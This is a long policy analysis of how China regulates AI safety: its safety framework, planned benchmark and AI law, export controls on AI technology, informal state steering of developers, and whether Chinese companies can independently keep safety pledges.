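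According to the preface, AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to predict and control it. One of the framework's five principles, preventing loss of control, calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control at all times. The framework also proposes work on shared international guidelines for catastrophic risks.

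The risks in these passages are close to the ones foreign safety researchers worry about. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers had described. But the framework uses *anquan* very broadly. Its list of risks also includes other countries' export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

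The framework makes promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence gives development and safety equal weight, and describes preventing risks as the starting point and the goal. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds the same pairing in the 2023 measures and in a speech Xi gave in July 2026. He argues that the government accepts that the two aims can conflict but insists on both, and has not yet decided how to balance them for open-weight models. A developer could find support in the framework for either delaying a dangerous model or not delaying it.

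A developer breaks no law by disregarding the framework's warnings. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is "not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. Its warnings could therefore influence what the CAC asks a developer in private.

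### The new benchmark and the planned AI law

The safety benchmark that MIIT announced in July 2026 was at a very early stage. Chen reports that a research centre under the ministry published a notice on 13 July asking companies and experts to help build it, with applications due the next day. There is no sign yet of a finished benchmark or of a rule requiring developers to use it.

The benchmark's design also stays close to the existing test. It is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, and the research centre helped draft that standard, so the benchmark probably reuses its list. The notice adds automated stress tests and attempts to get around a model's restrictions, so the benchmark may measure familiar risks more thoroughly. But its six areas are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, which do not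 include a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help make a pathogen.

A general AI law would matter far more, and China has been considering one for years. In May 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed such a law as "under preparation", according to Concordia AI. Two months later, an official of the legislature indicated that lawmakers would proceed step by step and rely on existing rules or minor legislation where they could. Concordia AI concluded in *AI Safety in China #21* that the law was still under consideration but not urgent. At least three groups of legal scholars, including one at Nanjing University, have written model laws, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

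The government has since sounded more determined. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law (覃 2026, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*). Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the full life cycle of AI. Covering the full life cycle could eventually extend the rules to training and to use inside a company, which the 2023 measures leave out. But Wang promised this coverage for the standards and guidelines, not for the law, and standards can be voluntary.

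The legislature was meeting that same week. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) lists drafts on water, Antarctica and cross-border corruption, but no AI law. People's Daily Online's report on the final votes, *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), includes only one AI measure, the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. China added a clause on AI when it revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes, but it still has no national law devoted to AI.

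### Compliance without a dangerous-capability test

A Chinese developer may be able to obey every binding rule without ever running a dangerous-capability evaluation. Such an evaluation measures what a model can do, preferably with its safeguards switched off, for example by giving it a real software flaw and seeing whether it can build a working attack. The filing test measures how a model responds to questions. A model that refuses all 2,000 questions may still be very good at hacking, and anyone who removes the refusals from an open-weight copy could use that ability.

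A developer's question bank may cover some severe dangers. For example, a careful company would include questions about making a poison, because such instructions could count as a threat to health or as content that other laws prohibit. The company would then learn whether the model gives these instructions to an ordinary user, but not whether the model's help is good enough to make a difference to a determined attacker.

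The export rules come closest to regulating a dangerous ability directly. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry jointly proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The draft would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). It would also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026).

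The list was a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but the requirement to register exports took effect immediately. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any listed technology, including when they license it for use abroad. A company might have to examine its model's abilities to decide whether the list covers the model. When registering, companies must give the parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and its expected value, but the announcement does not mention test results.

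The draft also has large exceptions. It exempts technology that is already open-source, automatically licenses future open releases, and does not treat API or app access as an export of the model. A developer could therefore publish the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws without first measuring that ability, unless officials decided the model fell under the ban on malicious-code technology.

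Judging by the published rules, the claim appears to be correct for an ordinary public chatbot, but the rules may not describe everything that happens in practice. CAC officials get access to each model before launch, and they could test it for dangerous abilities or ask the company for its results without telling the public. China has also adopted rules on ethics reviews of AI, and a reviewer might ask similar questions about a particular project. No published evidence shows that either practice has become a routine requirement.

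This also helps to reconcile two descriptions of Chinese regulation. Concordia AI sees something like a licensing regime, while Zhang (2024), then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued that the rules were lenient, offered the public little protection and mainly signalled support for growth. China is strict about who may open a chatbot to the public and what it may say, but much more lenient about what the underlying model can do. Zhang warned that such leniency could lead to accidents or even disasters.

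### When a promise becomes enforceable

The AIIA and Seoul Commitments are voluntary. The simplest way to make one of their promises enforceable would be for a regulator to write it into a binding rule, as regulators did after earlier industry pledges on algorithms.

Chinese rules already cover several of the AIIA promises, at least for public services. A company has to test a chatbot before launch and protect personal data. Under the standard, it should also explain the service's limits to users. The 2023 measures came before the AIIA Commitments, so in these areas the companies were partly promising to do what the state already required. No known rule requires companies to keep their Seoul promises to publish thresholds for severe risks and to stop when a model exceeds them.

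The CAC could change this without an AI law. If it required a safety framework with every chatbot filing, a company without thresholds could not launch. It could then suspend the service if the company breached its framework. This would still not cover models that companies used only internally, and it would do little about weights that were already public.

A company could also bind itself by contract. If Zhipu promised a named partner that it would withhold a model under certain conditions, and the contract set out what the partner could claim after a breach, a court could enforce the contract. The existing commitments are general statements to the public, so they are much harder to enforce.

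Courts may give companies' voluntary safety promises some indirect force. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on liability for AI. For generative AI software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault, not just that the system caused harm. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous. A victim's lawyer could argue that a developer was careless if it ignored its own published safety promise. This argument is untested, and it gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

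The police cyber bureau has described a similar danger for companies, saying that internal rules a company cannot prove it followed may count as evidence that it failed in its duties. The bureau was discussing legal duties on network, data and information security, not the AIIA Commitments. But if a company wrote an internal red-teaming policy to honour the Commitments and then ignored it, an inspector might use the policy against the company.

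The promise to hold back a dangerous model would be harder to enforce by any of these routes, because an inspector or judge would need to know what level of risk the company had agreed not to exceed. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have published no such level.

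## How does the state steer companies outside formal regulation?

Chinese officials influence AI companies through shareholdings, Communist Party branches, meetings with founders and instructions that never appear in a published rule. Most documented cases concern money, chips, staff and foreign ownership. There is much less evidence that officials use these channels to make companies test models for severe dangers or withhold models from release.

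### State investors in Zhipu and DeepSeek

A state fund that buys shares in a developer may gain votes, a board seat or early notice of the company's plans, depending on the terms. It may also gain influence beyond its contractual rights, because the company may want more money from the fund later.

In March 2025, Reuters reported that three cities had invested in Zhipu within a single month: more than 1 billion yuan from state-backed funds in Hangzhou, 500 million yuan from a state-owned group in Zhuhai and 300 million yuan from Chengdu. Zhipu is based in Beijing, so all three were investing to gain ties to a company from outside their own city.

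When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it had to disclose its main shareholders. The exchange generally requires early investors' special rights, such as vetoes, to end at listing. A city's fund should therefore have no more formal power per share than any other investor.

DeepSeek gave its state investor better terms than its private ones. In the June 2026 round, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang Wenfeng manages, according to The Decoder. They got no voting rights and cannot sell for five years. Only the state-backed AI investment fund invested directly and received voting rights.

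The state fund could not outvote Liang on whether to release a model, though unlike Tencent it can raise the matter as a voting shareholder. In May, Fortune had named a different state fund, the one that finances China's chipmakers, as the lead investor, but Liang was the largest backer, with about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, according to the South China Morning Post. At the company's new value of about 400 billion yuan, all the other investors together bought only around 7.5 per cent.

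### One-per-cent stakes with special rights

At some large internet companies, a state entity has bought about one per cent of a subsidiary and received rights that an ordinary one-per-cent shareholder would not get. People often call these holdings golden shares.

ByteDance is the best-known case among the main AI developers. In April 2021, a company owned by several state bodies, including a fund backed by the CAC, took a one per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. Reuters reported in August 2021 that the state-owned company could also appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance replied that the subsidiary handled only some of its video and information services in China and held licences those services needed.

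The social media company Weibo has described a similar stake in its annual reports to American investors. The state shareholder can appoint one of three directors at a Weibo subsidiary and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

These rights suit a regulator concerned with news and video. A veto over content might not cover the release of a model's weights, although a state-appointed director might learn of a planned release and object. The state fund invested in DeepSeek also reportedly has a right that other small investors lack, but it is an ordinary vote, not a veto.

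### What a Party organisation can decide

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch in any organisation with at least three full Party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to let the branch operate. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the Party organisation has a narrower formal role. It promotes the Party's policies, guides the company to obey the law and leads bodies such as the trade union, while the board and managers still decide whether to release a model.

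The secretary of a private company's Party organisation may also be a senior manager, so the organisation can have more influence than its formal powers give it. In April 2018, regulators closed Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance app for sharing jokes, because of its content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen Party work inside the company and to increase its staff of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

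In that case the regulator applied the pressure, and Party work was part of what ByteDance offered to regain official trust. There is no comparable public case in which a Party organisation changed a developer's decision about a dangerous model. Any such discussions would normally stay inside the company, so it is hard to tell whether they happen.

### Meetings and informal contact

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium at which Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's annual work report. State media publicised the meeting. An invitation like this shows banks, local officials and possible recruits that the country's leaders value a company, and it gives the founder something to lose. But there is no public sign that Li asked DeepSeek to do anything about safety, or that DeepSeek changed its plans afterwards.

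Routine contact with regulators probably matters more for individual models. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), one analyst wrote that developers regularly communicate informally with regulators. The analyst predicted that a company with a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos would seek informal approval before releasing it, for fear of a crackdown if it moved too hastily.

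Officials need these conversations too. Another ChinaTalk analyst pointed out that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. An official who asks whether a model is too dangerous to release may therefore have to rely on people who want to release it.

### Instructions on chips, travel and takeovers

Officials have told companies which chips not to buy. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had instructed companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to the newspaper, several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the chips and had begun tests with Nvidia's suppliers, but told the suppliers to stop after receiving the instruction.

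Officials have had less success encouraging companies to use Chinese chips than stopping them from buying foreign ones. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that officials urged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model.

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also needed approval from the authorities before travelling abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by the strategic importance of their work rather than by seniority. Ground News' *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba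 and DeepSeek* adds that both companies and MIIT declined to comment. If the report is right, officials can stop a DeepSeek researcher from attending a safety meeting in London even if the company wants to send one.

The state has intervened most openly in foreign takeovers. Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved abroad, for $2 billion. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export control laws. Ground News cites a Financial Times report that the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation.

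Some of this pressure has since become written rules. In June 2026 the authorities tightened control over overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. The October notice from the 商务部 (Ministry of Commerce) then required registration before a foreign owner takes control of any AI technology on the new draft export list, so a founder who wanted to repeat Manus's move would now have to notify the ministry first.

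### The 2026 debate on model weights

In the month before 7 July 2026, the commerce ministry met leading technology companies to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including models not yet released. Reuters based its account on three anonymous sources, who said that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part and that NDRC officials attended. None of the companies or ministries responded to its questions.

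In May, participants at a roundtable of Chinese legal experts had already proposed dividing open-source AI into levels. Developers of basic tools would complete a simple filing, and more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay in China or not be released publicly. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

Officials had more than one reason to consider limits. Two of the Reuters sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted to control dangerous models in a way similar to the one Washington was developing with American companies. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might come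 to see open models with serious cyber and biological risks as too dangerous to release.

Later in July, the Financial Times reported that the government was considering export controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Reuters could not verify that report either, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says people in the industry had warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and hurt Chinese companies abroad.

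The resulting draft export list of 16 October included only some of the July ideas. The table draws on the ministry's explanations, on Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and on *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

| Idea reported in July | What the October proposals contain |
|---|---|
| Limit foreign access to the most advanced models, closed or open | No limit on access through an API, website or app, and automatic licences for open releases |
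| Control exports of weights and training data | A ban on exporting models trained on "core data" and restrictions on those trained on "important data" |
| Control exports of chip designs | A ban on exporting design technology for certain stacked AI chips |
| Punish leaks or theft of AI technology under national security law | No such penalty |
| Restrict who may fund AI start-ups | No general limit on investors, but registration before a foreign owner takes control of listed technology |

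Chinese law classifies information whose leak could harm the country as "core" or "important" data. A developer that trains only on ordinary web text and books would probably handle neither, but a company that builds models for power grids or government offices might.

The draft therefore leaves most of today's open releases alone. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a way to let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep growing abroad while the government watches transfers of sensitive technology more closely.

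### Registration or permission?

On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

The difference between registration and approval matters to anyone who wants to make an agreement with these companies. The ministries' notice gives no grounds for refusing a registration, so on paper registration is closer to notification than to permission. However, the state-linked account described the outcome as rights that the companies had obtained, and a company might hesitate to publish a model if officials delayed its registration.

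People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models before it registered, *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes. Through registration, the ministry now learns about some releases in advance. MiniMax's registration covers "some recently released and upcoming models" (部分近期发布及即将发布的模型), according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

The state can restrain companies without telling them anything. In the same article, the founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses said that smaller companies had long had to guess where the legal limits lay, and that most had been cautious about expanding abroad to avoid risk. A written rule may give companies like this one more freedom than they had before.

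### Where the state's control runs out

On 12 July, days after Reuters revealed the talks, Bloomberg reported on an internal memo in which Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued that frontier AI should stay open to everyone. According to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026), Tang wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Zhipu had been at the talks, so Tang was taking a position on a matter the government was still considering.

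The memo was a fairly safe way to disagree, because Tang addressed it to staff and the government had announced no decision for it to contradict. Within days, President Xi Jinping also praised openness at the Shanghai AI conference, though he paired it with safety. Tang's position also suited Zhipu's business, since free weights had helped make its models popular abroad. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights in August, so the talks had not ended open releases.

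Companies can also try to change a rule before it takes effect. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that officials had listened fully to the main companies' suggestions before publishing the October draft. Those suggestions could explain why the draft differed from what officials had discussed in July, but officials may instead have raised the harshest options without expecting to adopt them.

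Different parts of the state also want different things from the same companies. DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June, around the time the commerce ministry was discussing limits on open models. Fortune reported that Liang had pledged in at least one meeting with investors to keep developing such models, and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund still invested. Semafor noted that restrictions could also undermine China's offer of open models as a development tool for poorer countries. There is no public record of ministries arguing over this, but it would have been hard to meet all of these aims with one strict rule.

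Local governments have their own interests. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu each invested in Zhipu within weeks of one another. A city that invests in a developer usually hopes for jobs, tax revenue and new business in return, so its officials have little reason to welcome a long delay to a flagship model. Having several cities as investors also gives Zhipu an alternative if one of them demands too much, although none could protect it from a direct order by the central government.

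### Steering on safety

Industrial and security policy explain most of the documented interventions. Officials who wanted companies to use Chinese chips told them not to buy certain Nvidia ones. Travel limits keep expertise in the country, and the Manus order kept a start-up out of American ownership. None of these steps required a company to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

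The October draft's ban on exporting malicious-code technology could reduce a severe risk, and the commerce ministry's spokesperson said one aim was to keep AI under human control. But the draft also covers solar panel manufacturing and chip design, where protecting China's industrial lead is a more obvious motive.

Officials could steer safety more directly by asking for the results of dangerous-capability tests or telling a company to postpone a release until its safeguards improved, but there is no confirmed public case of either. The ChinaTalk analyst who expected informal approvals also thought the government did not seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological capabilities. GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had both been released without visible scrutiny.

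The public record probably understates what officials do about safety. An order to stop buying chips affects Nvidia, its suppliers and their investors, so many people have a reason to talk to a journalist. If an official quietly asked Moonshot to weaken a model's hacking ability, only a few people would know, and neither side would gain much by revealing it.

The export proposals give some idea of the government's priorities. As 谢 and 黄 report, installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as a technology export, for which companies would need a licence. Lower-risk cases, such as a company's own cloud, would get automatic licences, and so would an open release to the whole world. Preventing misuse would call for stricter licensing of open releases than of installations abroad, because a company knows who its foreign customer is but not who downloads an open model.

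## Do Chinese AI companies decide for themselves or act for the state?

Chinese AI companies make many of their own safety decisions, but they cannot count on keeping a promise once officials tell them to break it. American developers also face government pressure, some of it secret. The clearest difference is that an American company can publicly refuse a government demand and ask a court to protect it, as Anthropic did in 2026, while no Chinese AI developer is known to have tried this.

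### Three views of a company's pledge

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, sees the AIIA Commitments mainly as an expression of Communist Party policy, calling them a "Party-led initiative that puts political security first". The best evidence for this view is the overlap between the signatories and the companies that helped write the state's content standard. Colville also argues that the Party's plans to use AI to build national strength limit what any one company or scientist can do, but accepts that companies have their own internal safety benchmarks, which vary.

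Another view is that the companies are profit-seeking businesses that bargain with a state able to overrule them. The best support for this view comes from legal scholars who study how Chinese companies deal with officials, including Curtis Milhaupt, Wentong Zheng and Angela Huyue Zhang. They were not writing about safety pledges, so applying their work to pledges takes some inference.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that industry pledges follow official policy but also help to shape it, and can bring Chinese practice closer to foreign practice. Singer's main evidence is that the AIIA Commitments share wording with the Seoul Commitments, and that the earlier AIIA pledge fed into regulation. Singer also says that China tends to launch its own version of an idea before joining an international one. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, about two weeks before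 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from Britain's 2023 summit. On this reading, the AIIA Commitments could have prepared more companies to sign the Seoul ones.

Colville and Singer disagree mostly about what the shared wording means. When a Chinese company promises red-teaming, Colville expects tests for political content, while Singer also expects tests for severe dangers. Both can be right about the same company. The law requires Tencent to test its chatbots for forbidden content, and Tencent also published outside evaluations of Hy4's frontier risks.

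### Why ownership is a poor guide to control

*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) concludes that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. If so, knowing that the state owns China Mobile and that Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek is not enough to tell whether either company acts for the state.

In one of their examples, the state-controlled liquor makers Maotai and Wuliangye had set minimum prices for their distributors. The NDRC called in the executives and warned them that they were breaking competition law. Officials did not use the state's votes as a shareholder to change the policy, but handled it as they might have with a private company.

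The NDRC went further with cooking oil producers in 2010. It had no formal power to set their prices, but it held three meetings with their executives and at one of them ordered a four-month price freeze. The producers complied, although nobody could have told from their shareholder registers that the state had this influence over them.

Companies also influence officials. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies, and of eight of the ten largest internet companies, were or had been members of party-state bodies such as legislatures. These seats carry little formal power, but they help founders get to know bankers and regulators and fend off local officials who want a share of the profits. Companies that serve the leadership's goals can also get subsidies and cheap loans. We therefore can't tell from a company's close relationship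 with the state which one is influencing the other.

The Party has tightened its hold on business since that study. In *Party-state capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that the term "state capitalism" no longer fits, because the Party now puts its political survival ahead of development. They point out that the Party expects entrepreneurs to follow its line and increasingly uses its power to discipline private companies. This supports Colville. But the Party would not need to discipline companies that already shared its aims, so the same evidence suggests that companies have aims of their own.

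In *China's Political Economy and International Backlash* (2022), the same three scholars argue that these changes have created a security dilemma with other countries, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their response then alarms the first country. This could affect even a safety pledge that a company made freely. A foreign government that regards every Chinese company as an arm of the state will put little trust in Zhipu's promises, and Zhipu has few ways to prove that government wrong.

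Zhang (2024) points out in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. The government therefore has little commitment to regulating them strictly, and American limits on chip exports have weakened that commitment further.

Zhang does not expect the leniency to last. In the Project Syndicate interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes repeated cycles of loosening and tightening. Information moves slowly up a rigid hierarchy, so regulators often act only once a problem is serious. The crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 cut their market value by more than $1 trillion.

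### What each view predicts for a safety pledge

If Colville is right, companies would promise roughly what officials want and would not promise foreigners anything the state has not accepted. The AIIA Commitments fit this view well, since a ministry's institute drafted them. Zhipu's signature in Seoul fits less well, because Zhipu promised to abandon a model that proved too dangerous, and no published Chinese rule required that promise. Officials may have approved it in private. But if any pledge that officials did not block counts as Party policy, almost no evidence could prove Colville's view wrong.

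If the companies are bargaining businesses, they should sign when signing requires little of them, keep the parts that help their reputation or sales, and avoid publishing limits that could delay a profitable model. Their behaviour mostly fits this. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed a domestic text that contains no promise to halt, while the three that signed the Seoul text have published no thresholds. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, and the delay also advertised the model's hacking skills to security firms. However, American developers have also weakened their pledges under competitive pressure, so much of this behaviour can be explained without factors specific to China.

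If Zhang's cycles hold, a Chinese pledge could go unenforced for years and then become a strict duty within weeks of a serious accident. No such accident has yet tested this prediction.

If Singer is right, more Chinese companies should sign commitments abroad, and more regulation should later follow at home. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments ten days after Singer's article appeared. No other Chinese company has signed since, and no Chinese rule yet requires developers to set thresholds for severe risks. Tencent's outside evaluations are better evidence that Chinese and foreign practice are converging, but neither pledge required them.

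The bargaining view fits the record best because it can explain both the companies' initiatives and their long silence about thresholds. But it doesn't help much in predicting how a safety disagreement between a company and officials would end, which a foreign partner needs to know before relying on a company's promise.

### Whether a company can consent

To be an independent counterpart, a company must be able to consent to an agreement, carry it out, give parties abroad evidence that it has complied, and keep its promise even if its government tells it not to. A company may be able to do some of these things but not others. American developers are a useful comparison, because no company is completely free of its own government.

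Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have agreed to an international text. No published Chinese rule required them to get permission first, though they may have asked anyway. Whether a company needs permission probably depends on what it is agreeing to. A company that licenses listed technology to a foreign partner now has to register with the commerce ministry, but a promise to withhold a dangerous model involves no export.

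A Chinese company may also argue later that the state compelled it to consent. Milhaupt and Zheng describe how, in the early 2000s, an industry chamber reviewed and approved the export prices of all Chinese vitamin C producers. Former officials staffed such chambers. When American buyers sued some of the producers for fixing prices, the producers replied that the Chinese government had compelled them. China's Ministry of Commerce took the unusual step of supporting them in court.

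A federal court in New York rejected this defence in 2011, finding that no Chinese law or regulation compelled the producers to fix prices. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed, accepting that Chinese law had required the producers' conduct. The producers had an interest in saying they had no choice, so their defence is not reliable evidence of how the chamber worked. But the case is relevant to AI because AIIA is also an industry body that works under a ministry's guidance. A developer in a dispute over a safety agreement could likewise blame the state, and outsiders could spend years trying to find out whether it was telling the truth.

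American companies also sign safety promises that their government has arranged. On 29 September 2026, President Trump brought the heads of leading AI companies to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding". The accord leaves room for later laws.

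CCTV News, part of China's state broadcaster, summarized the Accord in detail. Under the Accord, companies should set up internal controls and a team to run them, bring in independent outside reviewers, and have a committee of independent directors make sure the company fixes any problems. They should also monitor their models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The text lists no penalties for breaking these promises.

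The Accord and the AIIA Commitments are both voluntary texts backed by a government. The American signatories may have felt they could not refuse an invitation from a president who regulates them and buys from them, but they were freer to comment than the AIIA signatories. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start". No AIIA signatory is known to have publicly criticised the Commitments. The two countries differ in how freely their companies consented, but only in degree.

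### Whether it can perform

A Chinese developer controls most of what it would need to keep a safety promise. It chooses the training data, runs the tests and sets the release date. Zhipu delayed the GLM-5.3 weights, Tencent limited the hacking material in Hy4's training data and Moonshot reduced a model's cyber capabilities, all without any known order from the state.

The companies also seem largely responsible for their missing safety frameworks, since no official is known to have blocked one. A shortage of money or staff does little to excuse Zhipu, which has raised billions of yuan and only needs to write down the limits it would apply.

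If a safety agreement delayed Zhipu by six months, its state investors might press it to move faster, but American developers also answer to investors who dislike delays, so this difference, too, is one of degree. The American companies' main advantage is that most of them have published the frameworks that outsiders can use to judge them.

### Whether it can show evidence abroad

A Chinese company that keeps a promise may still be unable to prove it to foreigners, because several Chinese laws restrict what it may send abroad. Some of these laws are so vague that a cautious lawyer would advise against sending anything.

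Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. It must also pass a security assessment by the CAC before it exports "important data". Since March 2024, a company has had to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have told it to or have publicly announced that the data is important. A company could therefore probably send a table of test scores abroad without an assessment. It is less clear whether a foreign safety institute could count as a law enforcement agency. A research institute normally would not, but a company might worry about one that passed its findings to a regulator.

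State secrets are a harder problem because officials decide what is secret. The law on state secrets, which China revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. If a model's test results showed how to attack the power grid, officials could classify them. The revised law also mentions "work secrets", which are matters that state bodies handle that are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. A regulator's private response to a company's test results might count as one. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of espionage to other documents and data related to national security, so an employee who sent such material abroad could face a criminal investigation.

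The rules on software flaws are the most specific. Since September 2021, people and organisations that discover an undisclosed flaw in a product may not give the details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Testing a model's hacking ability can uncover such flaws. For example, Zhipu could tell a foreign partner that its model had found 50 new flaws in a browser, but not what they were, so the partner could not check the claim. Tests on flaws that are already public avoid this problem.

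An earlier dispute over audits shows how these restrictions can work. American inspectors have to examine the auditors of every company listed in the United States. For more than a decade, China largely kept them from seeing Chinese auditors' working papers, citing state secrecy and sovereignty. A 2020 American law put Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, at risk of removal from American exchanges. The companies could not resolve the dispute themselves. Inspectors got the access they needed only after the Chinese state reached an agreement with American regulators in August 2022, and by December the Americans reported full access.

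Project Syndicate quotes Zhang as saying that China might use its control over data to bargain with other governments. If so, officials could delay harmless test results because of an unrelated trade dispute.

Open weights partly solve this problem, because a foreign laboratory can download GLM-5.3 and test it without receiving any data from China. This makes some evidence about Chinese models easier to get than the same evidence about closed American ones. It does not make it easier to find out what Zhipu knew before release.

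American developers could not freely share their most sensitive results either. The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. Such a team would be very unlikely to show its findings to a Chinese company.

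China and the United States can both restrict the publication of evidence about severe dangers, but China's restrictions are broader and less predictable. They could affect routine material that an American company would be free to publish.

### Whether it can keep a promise against instructions

The hardest test of a company's independence would come if, for example, Chinese officials told Zhipu to publish a model it had promised a foreign developer it would withhold, or ordered it to stop sharing test results. No such conflict over AI safety has become public, so the best evidence comes from other disputes.

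The cooking oil producers obeyed an order that had no clear legal basis, and technology companies reportedly obeyed when the CAC told them to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. According to the Wall Street Journal, the CAC suggested in 2021 that the ride-hailing company Didi delay its stock market listing in New York, but Didi went ahead. Within days the CAC opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Didi left the New York exchange the following year and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan.

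The CAC's stated concerns were about data and security, and it found that Didi had committed offences. But other companies could easily conclude that ignoring a regulator's suggestion is dangerous. If ignoring a suggestion can have such consequences, a company would probably break a safety agreement on a direct order from the state.

Chinese companies sometimes argue with officials in public. In January 2015, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao accused an official of misconduct after a regulator reported that many of the goods it had sampled there were not genuine. The regulator took a critical document off its website and said the document had no legal force. In April 2021, during the crackdown, that regulator's successor fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Alibaba accepted the penalty and promised to comply. The contrast fits Zhang's account of cycles, since how freely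 a company can disagree seems to depend on the political mood.

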